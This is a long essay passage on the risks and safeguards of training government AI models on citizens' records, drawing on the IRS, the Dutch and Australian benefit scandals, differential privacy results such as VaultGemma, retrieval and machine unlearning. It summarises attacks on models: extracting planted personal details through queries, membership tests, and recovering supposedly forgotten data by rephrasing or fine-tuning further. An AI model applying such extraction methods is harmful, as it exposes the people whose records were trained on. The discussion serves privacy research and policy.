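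The evidence that could have stopped both schemes sooner was in officials' papers. In 2017 a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but parliament did not see her memo until 2020. Australian government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the method several times in 2017, but few outsiders knew because the government did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. An auditor would have learned more from searching those rulings, or from counting how many debts shrank when someone challenged them, than from a model trained on the claimants' records.

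### Who checks the IRS's models

When an agency uses AI to hold the public to account, someone has to check the AI. TIGTA reviewed five uses of AI at the IRS and published the results in September 2026. One had documents describing how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents, Bracken reported. IRS managers said staff had done the checks but had not prioritised documenting or standardising them. TIGTA warned that this could lead to inaccurate or biased outputs and large financial losses. The IRS agreed with the recommendations and said it would complete impact assessments for its high-impact systems in use as of November.

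Five cases are a small sample, and tests may have been run without being documented, but an outsider cannot tell whether they were. The missing documentation is also hard to excuse, because IRS policy calls for the agency to document, track and independently review its high-impact uses of AI.

TIGTA had already found, in May 2025, that the IRS had no adequate process for showing whether its audit models did better than the methods they replaced. GAO found another weakness in the random-audit programme that supplied the evidence on race. The IRS was piloting AI to choose the sample and had not fully documented the models, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. Random audits are used to check whether the other models work, so a mistake in choosing the sample would affect every later comparison.

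Much of this is out of public view. Of the 126 active uses of AI that the IRS listed in June 2025, 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is good reason to keep some audit rules secret, since publishing them would show cheats what to avoid. But secrecy leaves the public dependent on inspectors general with full access, and on the agency keeping records for them to inspect.

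### An answer with no document behind it

Suppose an SSA auditor suspects that some offices wrongly reject claims from people recovering from strokes. An ordinary database query gives her a list, say 412 rejected claims from the Dayton office, and she can open 50 of them to see what went wrong. A chatbot with retrieval can summarize the files and link to each one, so she can check the summary against them. If she asks a foundation model trained on the files, with no database attached, it may answer only "Dayton". The weights contain no list of the claims that led to this answer. The answer could come from thousands of real cases, a few memorized ones, or how often Dayton appears in the data.

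Government audit standards require "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for a finding, as TIGTA notes in its reports, and the model's answer would not meet them. Asking the model to explain its answer would produce more text from the same source. She could still use the answer as a tip, like an anonymous phone call, and run the query on Dayton next. The tip would be useful, but the finding would rest on the 412 claims.

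An auditor can test a model in ways she cannot test a caseworker. If SSA scores claims with a model, she can enter one claimant's file 10,000 times, changing the age, the postcode or the doctor's name, and see which changes move the score. A careful test of this kind could have shown Dutch officials that nationality raised the risk score, even if the software kept no record of its reasoning. But the auditor needs the version of the model that made the decisions, which is lost if the agency retrains each month and deletes the old weights.

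None of this gives Joan much at a hearing, where EPIC's objection about due process still applies.

### The best case for training

Supporters of training can accept all of this and still argue that queries find only what someone has thought to look for, and that some wrongdoing is visible only when records from different programmes are compared. Much government information is also in free text, such as doctors' letters and caseworkers' notes, which queries over columns don't capture.

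Evidence for the first point comes from the IRS, which already trains a model on nearly all individual tax returns each year, leaving out those it suspects of identity theft. The model learns how the lines of a return relate to one another, calculates the amount it would expect on each line, and gives a line a higher risk score the further the taxpayer's figure is from that amount. This resembles the method described earlier of hiding tokens and training a model to predict them. Because the IRS model doesn't learn from past audits, it can pick out oddities that examiners have never pursued, and it doesn't copy their habits about whom to suspect.

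The model also improved on the earlier process, in which staff chose the issues by hand and different employees reached different conclusions about the same returns. The IRS tested the model against staff in a controlled trial before adopting it. The agency then moved 14 people to examining returns, which it estimated would add about $26.1 million a year in assessments. Most important for an auditor, the model sends the examiner up to three specific issues to check on an actual return, and the examiner can ignore them.

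I would not stretch this success too far, an advocate of caution might say, and the caution is fair.

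## Safeguards and what they cost

The IRS model that checks tax returns does one job inside one agency. A foundation model trained on merged records would reach much further, and critics such as Schneier would want protections that hold even when someone misbehaves. Several safeguards come close, but each works against only some of the threats. Their effect on accuracy matters too. In the Dutch contest, foundation models did no better than boosted trees, so a safeguard that lowers accuracy by a few more points could remove the reason to train a foundation model.

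### Removing names

Before training, a developer can delete names, Social Security numbers, addresses and account numbers. This keeps them out of the weights and barely reduces accuracy, because an account number doesn't help to predict an illness.

The dates and events remain, and a few of them are enough to identify someone. Suppose each of 330 million people started one job in the past 15 years, and the starts fall evenly over the 180 months. Someone who knows the month Joan started can narrow the search to about 1.8 million people. A second such event cuts the number to about 10,000, a third to 57, and a fourth usually leaves only Joan. Real events bunch together, so it may take five or six. A former colleague would know when she was hired, when she went on leave, when she left and roughly when her son was born. If the developer kept only the years, the colleague would need about eight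 dates, but the model would lose the order of events within each year.

Merging records makes people easier to identify, because each agency adds dates that an outsider may know. Twelve privacy and AI experts convened by GAO in January 2025 warned that AI can re-identify people by cross-referencing datasets that each look anonymous. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) reports that data altered to protect privacy can still reveal people in some cases, and that attackers use machine learning to get around such protections. Deleting the sensitive fields would be safer, but the experts noted that a health or finance model needs accurate and often intimate information to make predictions.

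A less obvious drawback of removing names is that it becomes hard to tell whose records a model trained on. Knolle and colleagues note that a hospital then can't avoid using the model on patients whose records were in the training data, even though the model is more likely to miss new illnesses in those patients. SSA would have the same problem if it wanted to score Joan only with a model that had never trained on her records. A statistics office could keep a key that links the codes to people, but anyone with the key could undo the protection.

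### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a trained model. Imagine that a developer trains a model twice, once with Joan's record and once without it. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. Let *D* be the dataset with her record, *D*′ the dataset without it, and *M*(*D*) the model that comes out of training on *D*. The training is differentially private, with a privacy loss of ε and a tiny allowance for failure δ, if for every set *S* of possible models

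Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. It has to hold for every person's record, including the most unusual one, so a safe average can't hide exposed people.

The number ε is easier to judge through a membership test. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Joan's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the most confident the attacker could become is:

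| Privacy loss ε | Highest possible confidence after the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 97% |
| 20 | practically 100% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. At a privacy loss of 0, nobody's record could affect the model, so neither the attacker nor the model would learn anything from the records.

Developers usually get the guarantee by changing the way the weights move during training:

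1. The software takes a random batch of examples and works out, for each one separately, how that example would shift the weights.
2. If an example's shift is larger than a fixed limit, the software scales it down to the limit. Engineers call this clipping.
3. It adds the shifts together, then adds random noise whose size depends on the limit.
4. It moves the weights by the noisy average and adds the privacy loss of this step to a running total.

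Joan's casino winnings would produce a large shift, because the model gave them a low probability. Clipping shrinks that shift, and noise of about the same size then hides most of it. When 100,000 people in the batch share a pattern, their shifts add up in the same direction, so the noise barely matters and the model still learns that long medical leave often goes with depression.

Differential privacy therefore does nothing to stop Joan's neighbour from using that pattern to guess her diagnosis. It also doesn't answer Stanger's objection, because it is designed to keep the patterns that worried her.

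### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google released a model with 1 billion weights, then the largest open language model trained from the start with differential privacy. It was trained on about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy loss of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Private training needs very large batches to perform well, so Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences and trained on 2,048 specialised chips.

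To test memorization, the team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorization, though they had detected some in every earlier Gemma model, all of which were trained without the noise.

The loss of ability was large. These are percentages of correct answers:

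| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, similar size, no privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11 | 40 | 6 |
| Easy school science | 52 | 71 | 51 |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 39 | 61 | 48 |
| Everyday social reasoning | 46 | 49 | not reported |

The team's own summary is that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

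A government might lose less accuracy than the trivia score suggests, because a model of life histories relies more on patterns than on isolated facts. But VaultGemma did worse than GPT-2 at choosing how a scene continues, which also depends on patterns. Researchers could settle this by training the Dutch life-sequence model with and without the noise and comparing how well the two versions predict births.

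### Protecting a sequence or protecting a person

VaultGemma's guarantee limits privacy loss (ε) to 2 for each sequence. If a person's data fills ten sequences, the limit for that person rises to 20. A limit of 20 protects almost nothing, because the probability of a given output could differ by a factor of about e²⁰, or 485 million, depending on whether the person's data was included. Repeated copies also count separately, and the team's sampling could include the same document up to seven times.

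If the developer gave each person their own sequence, Joan's tokens might fit in one, at the 1,000 or so assumed earlier. Her doctors' reports would not fit, and any of her events that the developer added to her son's sequence would count separately.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that protecting each example can fail when one person's examples resemble one another, and *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) makes the same point about sequential data. Government records are a clear case because they often repeat a person's employer and address year after year.

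Knolle and colleagues compared protecting each record with protecting each patient in two large collections of heart traces. They measured whether a patient's old records shifted a model's predictions about that patient's new ones. When they protected each trace, a substantial share of predictions about later records still shifted, even at a privacy loss of 1. When they protected each patient, they found at most two affected later records in one collection and none in the other, at privacy losses from 1 to 1,000. The private models were less accurate at diagnosis, but part of the drop came from lost data, because Knolle and colleagues protected each patient by discarding all but that patient's most recent trace. They think better methods would close some of the gap.

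Consolidation helps here, though its supporters rarely say so. A developer can cap Joan's total influence only if all her records are together. If five agencies each trained a model with a privacy loss of 2 per person, the limit on her total loss would be 10 against someone who could query all five.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls protection for each person perhaps the most meaningful choice for text but notes that it can't prevent every leak of a secret. A secret that appears in several people's records, such as an affair or a shared address, has more influence than the limit for one person allows. Knolle and colleagues add that duplicate entries for one person and similarities between relatives also weaken the protection.

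### Private fine-tuning

An agency is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch, and the evidence on fine-tuning is very recent. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights on 75,000 examples of sorting news stories by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a passage. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data, some once and some up to 50 times, then gave each model the text before a planted detail and had it continue.

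The results at a privacy loss of 3 for two of the models were:

| Measure | LLaMA 3.2, no privacy | LLaMA 3.2, loss of 3 | Gemma 2, no privacy | Gemma 2, loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted details extracted after 50 copies | 94% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| News topics correct | 90% | 75% | 93% | 87% |
| Sentence judgements correct | 80% | 46% | 87% | 79% |
| Personal details in the passage listed exactly | 95% | 44% | 98% | 85% |

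The last row measures usefulness, so higher is better. The model had to find details in a passage it had just received, much as a caseworker might use it to pull names and dates out of a letter. The protection ruined LLaMA for this purpose, and its 46% on the sentence task is not far above the 33% that guessing would give. Gemma 2 lost much less. The loss of usefulness therefore depends heavily on the model, and an agency would have to measure it for the one it uses.

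Clipping without noise kept accuracy about the same or slightly improved it, but didn't reliably prevent leaks. It delayed them in some models, yet LLaMA still leaked every planted detail after 50 copies. Private pretraining didn't protect the data used later in fine-tuning either. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without noise, using the settings that gave it the best task performance, they extracted 98% of the details that appeared 50 times.

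The fall from 94% to zero is a large change in what an ordinary user could extract. However, the noise protected each example, not each person, so someone whose number appeared 50 times had a formal privacy loss of 150, which is no guarantee at all. The attackers could also only query the model, with at most ten tries for each detail, and someone who stole the weights could do far more. Per-example losses of 3, 5 and 8 gave almost the same results, so an agency concerned only about ordinary users could choose a looser setting and keep a little more accuracy.

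### More false statements

Private training also makes models produce more false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They had it write articles on the same subjects and used software to check each claim against the real article. On AI topics, 38% of the claims were correct without privacy, 34% at a privacy loss of 16 and 32% at a privacy loss of 8. The model had scored 33% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at a privacy loss of 8 seems not to have improved its accuracy. Human checkers also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

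Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At a loss of 13 or below, it learned none of them, even when each appeared 60 times in every pass through the data, or 900 times in all. They think noise spreads the model's probability over more possible words, including wrong ones. If so, the model produces something else in place of the missing fact.

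Differential privacy is meant to keep a model from retaining facts about any one person, but the noise it adds also hides rare patterns that an agency needs to know about, such as an unusual side effect or a fraud scheme with twelve known cases. Those patterns are the best reason to train on everyone's records, so differential privacy does the least harm to a model where training on the full population helps least.

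### Keeping the weights inside

If the weights never leave a secure data environment, as NHS England required for Foresight, everyone has to query the model through the agency. The agency's controls also guard against guesses about individuals that differential privacy doesn't prevent, because a reviewer can refuse a request for a named person's likely diagnosis.

Query limits delay the extraction of records more than they prevent it. If each query has a 0.1% chance of extracting a particular record, a user limited to 100 queries a day has about a 10% chance of extracting it in a day and a 95% chance within a month. To catch this, someone would have to read the logs and notice a month of questions about one person. The extraction tests by Noor and colleagues needed only queries, so keeping the model's weights in-house would not have prevented them.

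Who can query the model matters as much as how often they query it. Staff can check the tables a researcher takes out, but if a thousand caseworkers chatted with the model about individuals, they would produce far more text than anyone could check. An environment that relies on these checks therefore suits research much better than daily casework.

The arrangement causes delays and costs money, as the Dutch teams found with their supercomputer. There are ways to relax it, but they also have limits. Homomorphic encryption lets software analyse records without decrypting them, but GAO estimates that this can take up to a million times longer, so an hour's work could take 114 years. Other methods let several agencies compute a joint result without sharing their files, so a thief who breaks into one agency gets only part of the data. Those methods protect the files during training, but a model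 trained that way can memorize as much of its training data as any other.

### Looking records up instead of training on them

Retrieval avoids most of these problems because the records never enter the weights. Correction, deletion, access checks and audits work much as they do for an ordinary database. The agency can also look up records in each office's own database, so there is no merged store for a thief to copy.

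Retrieval doesn't let a model learn patterns across files. The model may summarise Joan's file very well, but it has no basis for saying that people with histories like hers usually return to work within two years unless someone has already worked that out. To find that pattern, an analyst would have to query millions of files or train a statistical model on a sample. This would often be enough, as it was in the Dutch contest.

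Retrieval also doesn't stop a caseworker with permission to see Joan's file from misusing it, and a future government can quickly widen the permissions. The logs help only if someone outside the agency reads them.

A model can also reveal whose records it has read, even if it was never trained on them. Some recent models make predictions by reading a table of past cases when asked a question. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) attacked two of these models using only their predictions. In a test on maternal health records, they could tell almost perfectly whether the most exposed person was in the table.

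Their alternative, PrivTab, may be the most promising design for an agency that wants predictions. They trained it only on simulated tables. It condenses the real records into a small noisy summary with a differential privacy guarantee, and every later prediction uses only that summary, so additional queries cause no more privacy loss. On 33 datasets it beat a private logistic regression and a private neural network when the privacy setting was moderate or strict. Fitting it to a new table took about 10 milliseconds, compared with minutes for the others. Alrawajfeh and colleagues also found that its lead over the neural network shrank as the tables grew, and a national benefits file would be very large. PrivTab sorts cases into categories and doesn't write text, and nobody has shown that the same method works for a chatbot. Ramesh and colleagues say that keeping retrieval for language models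 private over many questions remains difficult.

### Removing data after training

Suppose Joan wins a ruling that SSA unlawfully trained a model on her file. Retraining the model without the file would be so expensive that researchers have looked for ways to remove data from a trained model's weights, an approach usually called machine unlearning.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of these methods don't deserve the name, because removal should produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Many methods only make certain answers less likely, train the model to refuse, or filter what it produces. Testers have recovered supposedly forgotten material by rephrasing the question, asking in another language, training the model a little further or compressing its weights. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about Joan may pass an agency's test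 even though a thief with the weights could still recover what it memorized.

In November, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven methods of making a model forget data against four requirements. The model should forget the data and keep its other abilities. Outsiders should be unable to detect the removal, since it would show that the person was in the data. The developer should also be able to produce evidence of the deletion. No method met all four requirements, and three failed only because the model lost too much of its other abilities.

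Tiwary and colleagues propose a fix that brought all eleven close to a retrained model on forgetting, secrecy and evidence, though abilities still fell short. The fix has a serious drawback for a government, because the answers still come from the original model, with a filter that rejects any answer resembling the deleted data. The agency would have to keep the weights that still hold Joan's file, and it would have evidence of a deletion that had not happened in them.

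Differential privacy is a better answer when only a few people's records change. One common test for removal, described by Yoon and colleagues, uses the same inequality but replaces *M*(*D*′) with the retrained model. A model trained with a low privacy loss for each person already passes this test for Joan, with no change to its weights. The guarantee weakens with each additional person, however, and SSA's recent corrections covered tens of millions of records. For changes on that scale, the agency would have to retrain on a schedule, perhaps yearly, and accept that a corrected error could keep affecting people until the next run.

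### What US agencies do now

Federal rules leave most of these choices to the agencies. In March 2026, GAO compared guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) with ten privacy challenges its experts had identified. The guidance fully addressed two, workforce skills and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place, and partly addressed the other eight. It named no tools for differential privacy, did not explain how to store sensitive data so that staff can separate it from other data, and set no privacy measures for testing models. OMB had rules for AI bought from vendors, but GAO found no clear privacy rules or best practices for agencies that build their own.

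OMB's guidance requires impact assessments for high-impact uses, including effects on privacy, and warns agencies not to assume that a model carries the same privacy risk as the data behind it. President Biden went further in 2023 by ordering the government's standards institute to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, but Trump rescinded that order. GAO recommended that OMB list the known privacy risks and share guidance on the eight gaps. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

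GAO examined the written guidance, not each agency's practice, so some agencies may do better than the rules require. But in an earlier survey, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies said they had trouble applying privacy requirements to new technology. GAO's *The Federal Government Has Increased Its AI Use* (2026) adds that organisations with protections in place often can't measure how well those protections work. An agency in that position would not know what its model leaks.

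### Which safeguards meet which threats

A careful agency would combine several of these safeguards. It could train on a random sample, remove the names, limit each person's influence with differential privacy and keep the weights in a secure environment. I think that would meet most of the objection about leaks, though it would not satisfy EPIC on consent or Stanger on control. The harder problem is whether the protected model would still be worth training. It would be good at predicting common events from general patterns, but boosted trees already do that with a hundred variables. Supporters would have to show that the model could do something worthwhile that boosted trees cannot.

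| Safeguard | Extraction of a person's record | Membership test | Guesses from general patterns | Theft | Misuse by officials | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Stops names and numbers, leaves the history | Little effect | None | A stolen training copy is harder to use | Little effect | Hard to find a person's data later |
| Differential privacy for each person | Strong if the privacy loss is low | Strong if the privacy loss is low | None | Protects people if the weights are stolen, does nothing for the database | None | Accuracy, especially on rare cases, and more false statements |
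| Weights kept in a secure environment | Slows it | Slows it | Only if someone reviews the questions | Makes the weights harder to steal | Some, if outsiders read the logs | Delay, and little use for casework |
| Retrieval with access checks and logs | Nothing in the weights, but answers show records to permitted users | Possible if the answers reveal who is in the data | Some, since no model has learned the population's patterns | None for the database | Some, if outsiders read the logs | Cannot learn from millions of cases |
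| Removal after training | Often only hides the record | Can reveal that someone asked for removal | None | None if the original weights survive | None | Lost ability, or a full retraining |
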